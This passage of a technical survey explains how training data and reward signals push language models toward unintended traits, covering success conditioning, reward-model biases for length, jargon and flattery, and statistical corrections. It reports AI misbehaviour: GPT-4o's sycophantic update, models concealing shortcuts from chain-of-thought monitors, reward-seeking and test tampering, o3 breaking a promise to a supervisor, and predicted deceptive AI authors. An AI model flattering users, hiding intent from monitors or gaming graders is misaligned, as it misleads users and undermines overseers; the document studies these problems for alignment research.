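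This proof doesn't contradict the earlier failures, because it compares the model with its data instead of with the best possible behaviour. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, again with ε = 0.01, a good action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the data. The rest is a bad action that succeeds 1% of the time. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so a model that imitates the successes succeeds 50% of the time. That is far below the possible 99%, but far above the 2% in the data. Even the model that gambled and averaged −0.17 did better than its records, which averaged below −0.5.

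The guarantee also requires a suitable definition of success. When returns vary by degree, Russo's faithful version rescales them to lie between 0 and 1 and treats each one as the probability that the attempt counts as a success. In practice, people more often count every return above some threshold as a success, and this proxy is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. In Russo's example of the danger, one of 100 options returns 0.9 on average, with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5, but usually return close to either 0 or 1. The table shows how often a model would choose the best option after imitating the successes, if the returns of the other 99 all followed the middle one of the distribution shapes that Russo allows.

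| What counts as success | Share of choices that go to the best option |
|---|---|
| No selection | 1.0% |
| Each return taken as a probability of success | 1.8% |
| A return above 0.8 | 3.0% |
| A return above 0.99 | 0.2% |

A moderately high threshold works better than the faithful version, because the best option nearly always passes it and the others usually don't. A very high threshold mostly selects options with volatile payoffs.

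Russo's theorem concerns only the success rate. If successful answers also tend to be longer or more flattering, a model that imitates them will pick up those attributes too, and the theorem puts no limit on such off-target changes.

### Requests for better work than any human's

A prompt can act like a requested score, because a language model has learned from writers of very different skill. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor that continues a document with whatever would most probably come next. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model at least appeared to attempt one.

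They expect problems when a request goes beyond what people can do. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. The data lack overlap here because no work is both beyond human ability and written by a human. A model that predicts work of that quality may therefore also predict an AI author.

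Suppose AIs write 1% of the documents on a subject, and 1 in 10 of those documents reaches the requested quality, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the documents humans write. By Bayes' rule, AI-written documents then outnumber human-written ones by about 10 to 1 among documents of that quality.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that the predicted author could be an AI with harmful aims. The model would then produce its best guess at what a deceptive system would write, even if the model had no such aims and was much less capable than the system it was imitating. They discuss several ways to avoid this:

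- The prompt can describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But the model may give some probability, say 1%, to a deceptive AI that already exists and can fake any evidence. A described event with a probability below 1% would then make the deceptive AI the likelier explanation.
- Developers can train only on older text, or remove all AI-written text. The first option gives up a lot of useful data. The second fails if some AI text slips through, or if the model predicts that an AI would get people to write on its behalf.
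- The prompt can describe a world in which developers build AI by safer methods, but somebody has to know which methods those are.
- Users can split a task into many small requests, each within human reach. They can't feed the answers back in as new prompts, because a year of research that appears overnight is itself a sign of an AI author.
- Users can accept only proofs that a computer can check, which rules out most useful work.
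- Users can ask for less. They would start with modest requests, make them gradually more demanding, and stop when the answers no longer improve.

Hubinger and colleagues think that careful prompts could safely bring out work at the level of the best conceivable group of humans, but not beyond it.

There is little direct evidence for the problem. GPT-3.5 ended one article about AI with the statement that "an AI writer" had written it, but Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model's fine-tuning may have encouraged this. The argument also requires that a model still works by predicting authors after developers train it with rewards, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure that it does. A model rewarded for correct answers may give better answers without representing any particular author.

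### Ways past the experts in the data

A model can surpass the people it imitates without being asked for greater skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on records of online chess games, limiting each model's data to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The records didn't include the ratings, so the researchers couldn't ask for a higher one. Instead they lowered the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next move. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them.

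Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose players find the best move in some position 40% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over six other moves. A model that copies these proportions also plays the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it plays that move every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the players contribute equally in every position, a model that reproduces their average behaviour can't beat the best of them, so the low temperature is needed to do so.

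A vote removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but not those that most players share. It also can't select a move that hardly anyone plays. Zhang and colleagues found that the method needs varied data, and they connect this with the third model's failure.

Repeated success conditioning can go much further, because the model supplies new data. In the example where the good action made up 1% of the data, one round raised the success rate from 2% to 50%. If the improved model then makes fresh attempts and learns from the successes again, the rate reaches 98%. Russo shows that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, is success conditioning with fresh attempts after every small update. The range of the data changes as the model does, and a test of success replaces the human expert. The process can still stall if the model never tries the actions that would work.

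Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the best models surpass human experts on many of these tasks. A model can therefore learn to do more than a request could get from it after training on fixed data alone.

### Requests for a later date

No training text comes from the future, so a model may treat a document dated 2050 as a present-day document with a false date. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same text with an earlier date. Its answers were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that the model treats text from the future as fiction.

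In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) tried a more direct way to shift a model to another time period. They fine-tuned the language model T5 on text from a single year and subtracted its original weights from the new ones. The difference, called a *time vector*, resembles an attribute direction but changes the model's weights instead of its activations. They then averaged the vectors for the first and last years of a dataset and tested the result on the years between.

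| Vector used | Error in predicting news text (lower is better) | Quality of news summaries | Identifying the party of a tweet's author |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 13.92 | 38.6 | 0.69 |
| Last year | 13.84 | 35.1 | 0.70 |
| Average of the two | 13.77 | 38.9 | 0.78 |
| The tested year itself | 13.65 | 42.4 | 0.83 |

The average beat both of its ingredients on all three tasks, although for summaries it barely beat the first year's vector. This is interpolation. To reach later years, Nylund and colleagues used an analogy. With tweets labelled by party for 2015 but not for 2020, they estimated

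2020 task vector ≈ 2015 task vector + (2020 text vector − 2015 text vector),

with a separate multiplier for each term. This saves the work of labelling tweets from 2020, but it still requires ordinary text from that year, so it can't produce a model of a year that nobody has seen.

The results for later years probably overstate the benefit, because Nylund and colleagues tried 324 combinations of multipliers and reported the best. On many tasks, just lengthening the 2015 vector also helped. That adds no information about later years, so some of the improvement must have a cause other than the date.

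Time vectors also contain more than the passage of time. Models fine-tuned on one month of news did relatively well on the same month in other years. A vector from January to December would therefore include a change of season as well as eleven months of events.

*TARDIS* (Shin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture in activations. The researchers steered a model towards a target year by adding a vector, the difference between its mean activations on texts from that year and on texts from the training year. This raised its accuracy in classifying texts from the target year by up to 19.2%. But in one of the three tasks, identifying which newspaper had published an article, they had to subtract the vector instead.

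They attribute this to two things that change together from year to year, the vocabulary and the share of texts with each correct answer, such as the share of tweets by Republicans. Adding the vector shifts the model's answers towards the target year's shares. Subtracting it makes the new texts look more like the ones the model learned from. In the newspaper task, the shares stayed balanced, so only the vocabulary mattered.

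Shin and colleagues tested this by varying the shares while keeping the year fixed. Adding the vector helped more as the shares moved further apart. When they kept the shares fixed and changed the year, subtracting the vector helped. This is good evidence that the vector's "later date" was partly a change in how common each answer was.

They also extrapolated by multiplying a one-year vector by the number of years to the target. This sometimes worked better than a vector computed from the target year itself, but sometimes performance collapsed. The main experiments used a model with only 60 million parameters and tested only classification, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could write convincingly as if from a later year.

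### What quality filters select

Developers also select for quality before training. They collect far more web pages than they want to use, score each one with a *quality filter*, and keep those with high scores. A page can score highly for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The filter scores a text by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and popular web articles rather than random web pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points.

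Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored slightly higher. For example, doubling local home values was associated with an increase of 1 point. All the school and area characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

The scores agreed poorly with other judgements of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sources did not differ significantly in score. In essays from an English-language exam, the assigned question mattered much more to the score than the grade did, and one question about advertising raised the score by 67 points. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

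Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. For two newer filters, they matched the mix among the selected pages but chose pages at random within each combination of topic and format. They then trained billion-parameter models on each set and averaged their scores over nine tests. Without a filter, the average was 51.6.

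| Filter | Score with the filter | Score with its mix alone | Share of the gain from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, which rates educational value | 54.2 | 53.8 | 84% |
| DCLM-fasttext, which looks for text like a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations | 55.1 | 52.8 | 35% |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit therefore came from changing the topics and formats, while DCLM-fasttext's benefit depended more on which pages it selected within them.

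Wettig and colleagues also did the reverse, fixing the mix and using each filter to choose pages within it. With a mix designed to do well on two of the tests, random pages averaged 54.6, and pages chosen with the filters averaged 56.2 and 56.1. The filters must have selected for something besides the 24 topics and 24 formats. That could be better writing, but it could also be narrower subjects, because a single category covers all of science and technology.

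The best pages also depend on the test. FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 30.3 to 34.3, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 57.5 to 56.0. With the designed mix, which included many more tutorials, the same filter led to scores of 34.2 on MMLU and 62.5 on HellaSwag.

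## Evidence from preference data and reward models

Developers usually score a model's answers with the help of people's choices between pairs of answers. The answers people prefer are often longer, more neatly formatted and more agreeable than the ones they reject. A model trained on these choices can therefore learn to produce these traits whether or not they make an answer better.

### From choices to a reward

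A *reward model* is a language model adapted to give each answer a single number, r. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the usual recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Training then adjusts the rewards to fit those choices, assuming that

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

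Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the better one 73%. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. If this worked perfectly, the result would be

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r/β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Guidance in image generators has the same form, with 1/β in the role of the guidance scale, and both turn small differences into large ones.

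*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a popular preference dataset. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. If jargon alone explained this, it would be worth a reward of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. If a model were equally likely to give an answer with jargon or an equally good one without, training at β = 0.1, a common setting, would make it choose the one with jargon about 85% of the time. The preference for lists was stronger, at 65.5%, and the same calculation gives odds of about 600 to 1 in their favor.

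### A preference for longer answers

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Anthropic's collection of human choices. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human choice, before and after a correction for length.

| Reward model | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | All pairs |
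|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

When the better answer was shorter, the standard Gemma model did worse than a coin toss.

A short calculation separates the preference for length from the ability to recognise better answers. Suppose differences in reward are normally distributed, with a quality signal q and a bonus b for the longer answer, both in standard deviations. For the standard Qwen model,

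Φ(q + b) = 0.807 and Φ(q − b) = 0.569,

where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. The solution is q = 0.52 and b = 0.35. Because longer answers win 58% of the time, some bonus improves the predictions, and the best one is ln(0.58/0.42)/(2q), or about 0.31. Ordinary training therefore gave length roughly the weight that best predicts people's choices. As in the calculation by Funke and colleagues, correct labels led to a model that uses the correlation. After the correction, q is still 0.52 but b is only 0.11, so the model recognises quality as well as before.

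Zhao and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward from length alone, and penalise the reward model when its scores correlate with that prediction. The predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so deducting a fixed amount per token would not match it. A Qwen model trained on the corrected reward model's choices gave answers averaging 174 tokens instead of 254, and its length-adjusted win rate against the starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may want longer answers when they contain more detail, in which case removing all correlation with length would remove part of what the reward model is meant to capture.

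### Training directly on preferences

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly. The best known is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). The trained model then has an implicit reward for each answer, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new probability and its original one.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and measured how well the length of a new answer predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted reward much better in the smallest model than in the larger two, and better when a stronger penalty kept the model close to its starting point. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to change, relies on the simplest features that predict the choices. How much of the reward follows length is a different measure from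 how long the answers become.

With GPT-4 as the judge, quality first rose and then fell as training moved the models further from their starting point. It roughly followed

R = d(c₁ − c₂ log d),

where R is quality, d is the square root of a standard measure of the distance moved, and c₁ and c₂ are fitted constants. Quality peaks where log d = c₁/c₂ − 1. With a weak penalty, models were often at their best after only a quarter of the data. Adding a correction for length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. The models must have been exploiting something besides length.

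### Extending the change made by training

If preference training moves a model in a good direction, it might help to move it further the same way. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tried this with a method called ExPO. Let θ₀ be the model's weights before preference training and θ₁ its weights afterwards. ExPO calculates

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀),

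with no further training. It is the same operation as adding a smile vector at more than its normal length, applied to the weights. The change contains whatever preference training taught the model, including a preference for length, and Zheng and colleagues warn that ExPO can amplify that too.

ExPO was tested on twelve public models, and for each one a reward model selected the best value of α between 0.1 and 0.5. A GPT-4 judge then compared the answers with those of a reference model. The win rate rose for all twelve, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. After a statistical adjustment for the judge's preference for long answers, the average gain was 2.1 points, so about half of the apparent improvement depended on length. In the most extreme case, a gain of 10.1 points shrank to 2.4.

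A controlled test compared versions of one model trained on different amounts of the same preference data. The preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. GPT-4 had chosen the preferred answers, so human raters can't have caused the difference in length. The table shows win rates adjusted for length.

| Share of preference data used | Before ExPO | After ExPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
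| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 5.6 points |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.8 points |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.4 points |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 2.0 points |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 2.8 points |

The version trained on 20% of the data ended up slightly better than the one trained on all of it. Even a very small α made the answers of the version trained on 40% much longer, without a lasting gain in reward. Zheng and colleagues think this version had learned length as a shortcut, and they found a similar pattern when they trained for longer or at a higher learning rate. This is plausible, but the version trained on all the data gained more than the one trained on 40%, so the direction doesn't simply get worse with more data.

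### Formatting, jargon and flattery

Correlations in preference data can't show whether a reward model responds to jargon or to the expertise that often comes with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used pairs of rewritten answers to test five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to strengthen one attribute, then rewrote the result to weaken it again, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per attribute.

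Four reward models, all trained on the dataset tilted towards jargon and lists, favoured the version with the strengthened attribute more than 60% of the time. They disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of pairs on average, and in more than half of pairs for jargon and vagueness. An attribute's strength correlated positively with the models' choices (+0.36 on average) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

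Jargon's correlation with human preference was lower in the rewritten pairs than in the original data, as we would expect if jargon in ordinary answers accompanies knowledge that people value. But the two sets of choices came from different sources, and an attribute is easier to notice when it is the only difference.

People chose the flattering answers about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose them about as often. Three commercial language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the human choices didn't contain.

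Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted attribute. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had not favoured either attribute more than people did, so the extra pairs made them favour both too little.

### An attempt to separate causal features

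These corrections need someone to name the unwanted attribute first. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to avoid this with a method called CausalRM. It splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. Four pressures shape the split during training:

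- The causal part must predict which answer people preferred.
- A penalty limits how much information each part can carry.
- The two parts together must allow a decoder to reconstruct the original description.
- A second predictor tries to guess the preferred answer from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make the guess fail.

To test it, Yang and colleagues added a false cue, the opening "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. The table shows accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data.

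| Reward model | Accuracy with the planted cue | Change from training without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| InfoRM (limits information only) | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, but it uses a fixed opening phrase, which is much easier for a reward model to ignore than agreement with a user's mistaken opinion. Their test of length used solutions to maths problems. The other reward models gave longer solutions lower rewards, the opposite of the usual bias, while CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with length. The test included only preferred solutions, and longer ones may belong to harder problems, so rewards that stay level across lengths aren't necessarily correct.

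The training also doesn't ensure that the "causal" part contains only causes, because nothing in the preference data identifies which predictive features are causes. If length helps to predict people's choices, the second predictor can use any trace of it in the non-causal part. Training therefore pushes length out of that part, but the causal part can keep it. The limit on information may explain much of the benefit, since InfoRM has only that limit and already avoided most of the loss.

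The same experiments show that a reward model's accuracy on fixed preference pairs is a poor guide to the results of optimising against it. On maths, InfoRM's accuracy was 66.1%, close to the standard reward model's 67.9%. But a language model trained to maximise InfoRM's reward solved only 48.0% of problems, down from 66.9% before that training. Training with the standard reward model instead gave 67.8%, and training with CausalRM gave 74.0%. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between a model's accuracy on preference pairs and the quality of its answers among models of the same size.

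### Cases from developers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it noted can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

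OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The user trial could not substitute for one, because it measured approval, as the new reward did. The account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once.

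Google reported a different kind of failure in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Monitoring is useful because models usually write about the shortcuts they take, and the penalty weakened that link. Anyone who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar result in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the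 Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They penalised the reasoning deliberately, and the model learned to hide its intent while it went on cheating. They advise against strong training pressure on written reasoning.

### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

In reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores each attempt, for instance by running tests on a program. If the grader gives high scores to what users want, a model that tries to serve users behaves identically to one that tries to satisfy the grader, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the tendency to try to satisfy the grader *reward-seeking*.

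Reward seeking is different from *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a program's tests but doesn't, because it concludes that a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behaviour looks exactly as intended.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two aims by changing what a model believes about its grader:

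1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
2. Write a second set with the two preferences exchanged.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare the styles they use.

If the grader and the users prefer opposite styles, the measure is

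(rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the users prefer it).

A positive result means the grader has more influence. The parties' preferences have to be opposed because, when the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a change of style could have been an attempt to please any of them. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised such a prompt as a test.

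They first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence grew during the run, whether it was compared with that of the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. The balance among those other three changed much less, although a general improvement in absorbing the documents would probably have changed it too.

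In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership over whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
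|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the second set of documents, the late snapshot looked more honest than the early one. An ordinary honesty test under those conditions would have ranked the late snapshot higher, even though the early snapshot's honesty depended less on the grader.

The method also detected a difference in models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks, where the models learned to tamper with the tests. This training raised the grader's average advantage on one style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

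This is an intervention on the suspected cause, so it is much stronger evidence than a model's ordinary behaviour. But fine-tuning on the documents may have had side effects, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models broadly before and after. The evidence for growth over time comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the model may have learned the documents' claims without using them in the tasks, a problem Højmark and colleagues met in early experiments.

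### Why more varied training may not help

The usual way to break a misleading correlation is to add examples in which it fails, but the essay *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

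As a rough illustration, suppose training reinforces successful behaviour 1,000 times across 10 equally common environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be reinforced at most 100 times, or at most 10 times if there are 100 environments. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, so it can be reinforced up to 1,000 times in either case. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can still dominate by the end of training if the environments are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

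If the graders are accurate, a model that serves users also scores well in every environment, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Grader mistakes do favour it, because when a grader rewards something users would not want, a reward-seeking model scores higher than one that serves users.

More environments can't supply the missing comparison, because in all of them the reward is whatever the grader gives. Rewarding a model for ignoring its grader would require a second grader, and a reward-seeking model could learn to score well with that one instead. Methods such as invariant risk minimisation keep the predictors that hold in every environment, so they would not remove the grader's judgment as a predictor of reward.

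## Trials of reweighting, adjustment and projection

Statistical corrections leave the collected data as they are and change the calculation. An analyst can weight some examples more than others, estimate the effect of an unwanted attribute and subtract it, or remove the direction that represents the attribute in a model's internal space.

### Weighting rare combinations

*Inverse-probability weighting* weights each example by one divided by the probability of its target value, given its other attributes. In CelebA, smiling men are 17% of all faces and men are 42%, so each smiling man gets a weight of 42/17, or about 2.5. Smiling women are 31% and women are 58%, so each smiling woman gets 58/31, or about 1.9. Weighting the unsmiling faces the same way makes both the smiling and unsmiling groups 42% men, so maleness cancels from the difference between their means. White's balancing had the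 same effect, but used equal shares of men and women.

Weighting makes the averages noisier. If the values y are independent and have variance σ², the weighted average Σwy/Σw has a variance of σ²·Σw²/(Σw)². A plain average of n values has a variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the *effective sample size*.

Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 polite texts are formal and 100 are informal. To give the two kinds equal shares, each formal text gets a weight of 1 and each informal text a weight of 99. The weights add up to 9,900 + 9,900 = 19,800, and their squares add up to 9,900 + 100 × 99² = 990,000. The effective sample size is 19,800²/990,000 = 396, so the typical error of the weighted average is about five times that of a plain average of all 10,000 texts.

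With two groups and equal shares, the formula simplifies to 4n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), so the effective sample is always less than four times the smaller group. White's correction reduced the effective number of smiling faces by only 9%. With only one informal text among the 10,000, the effective sample would be about 4, and that text would supply half of the average, including anything peculiar about it. Capping the largest weights reduces the noise but restores some of the confounding. If there are no informal texts, reweighting cannot remove the confounding.

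### Regression adjustment

Regression adjustment estimates the contributions of several attributes together. For each number x in a face's encoding, an analyst fits

x = μ + γ · smiling + θ · male + error.

The values of γ, one for each number in the encoding, make up a smile direction with maleness held fixed. This version avoids very large weights by assuming that a smile changes men's and women's encodings by the same amount. The same assumption allows estimates for combinations with no examples. CelebA has no women with mustaches, so the regression would estimate the effect of a mustache from men and apply it to women, and the data could not show whether that was right. If two attributes always occur together, the regression has no unique solution.

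A common shortcut, *linear residualisation*, regresses x on the unwanted attribute alone and keeps what is left over. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, shows what this loses. Suppose a disease and age both affect a measurement from a brain scan, with all three in standardised units:

x = 0.5 · disease + 0.3 · age + error.

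If disease and age have a correlation of 0.6, the slope of x on age alone is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, because older people also have more of the disease. Subtracting 0.6 × age therefore removes part of the disease's effect. *Causality-aware adjustment* fits x on both attributes and subtracts only 0.3 × age. It can make the same subtraction for a new patient without knowing the diagnosis.

| Adjustment | Covariance of the measurement with disease |
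|---|---|
| None | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68 |
| Linear residualisation | 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.32 |
| Causality-aware | 0.50 |

In general, residualisation multiplies the wanted covariance by 1 minus the squared correlation, so at a correlation of 0.9 only 19% is left. Chaibub Neto proves that, in large samples, residualisation never keeps more of this covariance than causality-aware adjustment does, for any number of confounders. In the simulations, residualisation never predicted more accurately than causality-aware adjustment, and its errors varied more when the link between confounder and outcome differed between training and test data.

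Both methods need a model that fits the data. When the simulated effects were curved, predictions after a straight-line causality-aware adjustment still depended on the confounder. Fitting flexible curves instead removed this dependence.

Chaibub Neto also tried the adjustment on coloured digits in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020). In the training data, colour matched the label for 98% of the digits. After a neural network learned to classify the digits, Chaibub Neto adjusted the 16 numbers in its last hidden layer and trained a simple linear classifier on them. Without adjustment, accuracy fell steeply as the match between colour and label weakened or reversed in the test data. The adjustment kept accuracy high throughout, but lowered it where colour still predicted the label well.

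For comparison, Chaibub Neto balanced the four combinations of label and colour by discarding some images of the common combinations and adding 24 rotated copies of each image of the rare ones. This also helped, but less than the adjustment did when the test data differed most from the training data. The copies increased each rare combination from 600 images to 15,000, but these still contained only 600 different pieces of handwriting.

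The adjustment worked only with a linear classifier. A random forest, which can use curved relationships and combinations of features, still picked up the colour from the adjusted numbers.

### When adjustment removes too much

An analyst can also hold fixed something that is part of the intended change. Suppose a smile changes some number in the encoding by 1.0 directly and by another 0.5 because it opens the mouth. A regression that includes mouth opening gives 1.0, the effect of a smile with the mouth held still. This leaves out a third of the effect of a natural smile.

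Causes of the target need different treatment. For example, practice makes people more skilled. A regression that includes years of practice compares people who have practised equally but differ in skill. Requiring a measure of skill to contain no information about practice is much more drastic, because the measure must leave out the skill that came from practice. If skill and practice have a correlation of 0.7, residualising skill on practice removes 49% of the variance in skill.

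Liang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Additive Adversarial Learning for Unbiased Authentication*, state this as a theorem. They look for features f that identify the target a perfectly and reveal nothing about another attribute b:

P(a | f) = 1 and P(b | f) = P(b).

According to the theorem, no features can meet both conditions if b causes a, but some can if a causes b. As the conditions are written, however, features can meet both only if the two attributes are uncorrelated, whichever one is the cause. In CelebA, for example, smiling and having an open mouth are correlated, so features that reveal for certain whether a face is smiling also reveal something about whether its mouth is open.

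Liang and colleagues propose switching off the separation for any attribute that causes the target, which requires someone to supply the causal diagram. Their method also combines features from different pictures to imitate missing combinations. In one test, the digits 0 to 4 appeared only on green backgrounds during training and 5 to 9 only on pink, and the test data swapped the colours. Accuracy rose from 21% with ordinary training to 84% with their method. In another test, which involved recognising 211 celebrities who wore glasses only in the training pictures or only in the test pictures, accuracy rose only from 11% to 15%.

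### Projection

Projection needs only two attribute directions. If d_a and d_b have length 1, then

d' = d_a − (d_a · d_b) d_b

is the part of d_a at right angles to d_b, since d' · d_b = d_a · d_b − d_a · d_b = 0. This is the subtraction that let Shen and colleagues age faces without making them more male.

Attributes can be correlated even when their directions are perpendicular. North and east are perpendicular, but in a country that stretches from south-west to north-east, towns farther north also tend to be farther east. The covariance between positions along two directions u and v is uᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is zero for every perpendicular pair only if the activations vary equally in all directions, which is true of PGGAN's random numbers but generally not of a language model's activations.

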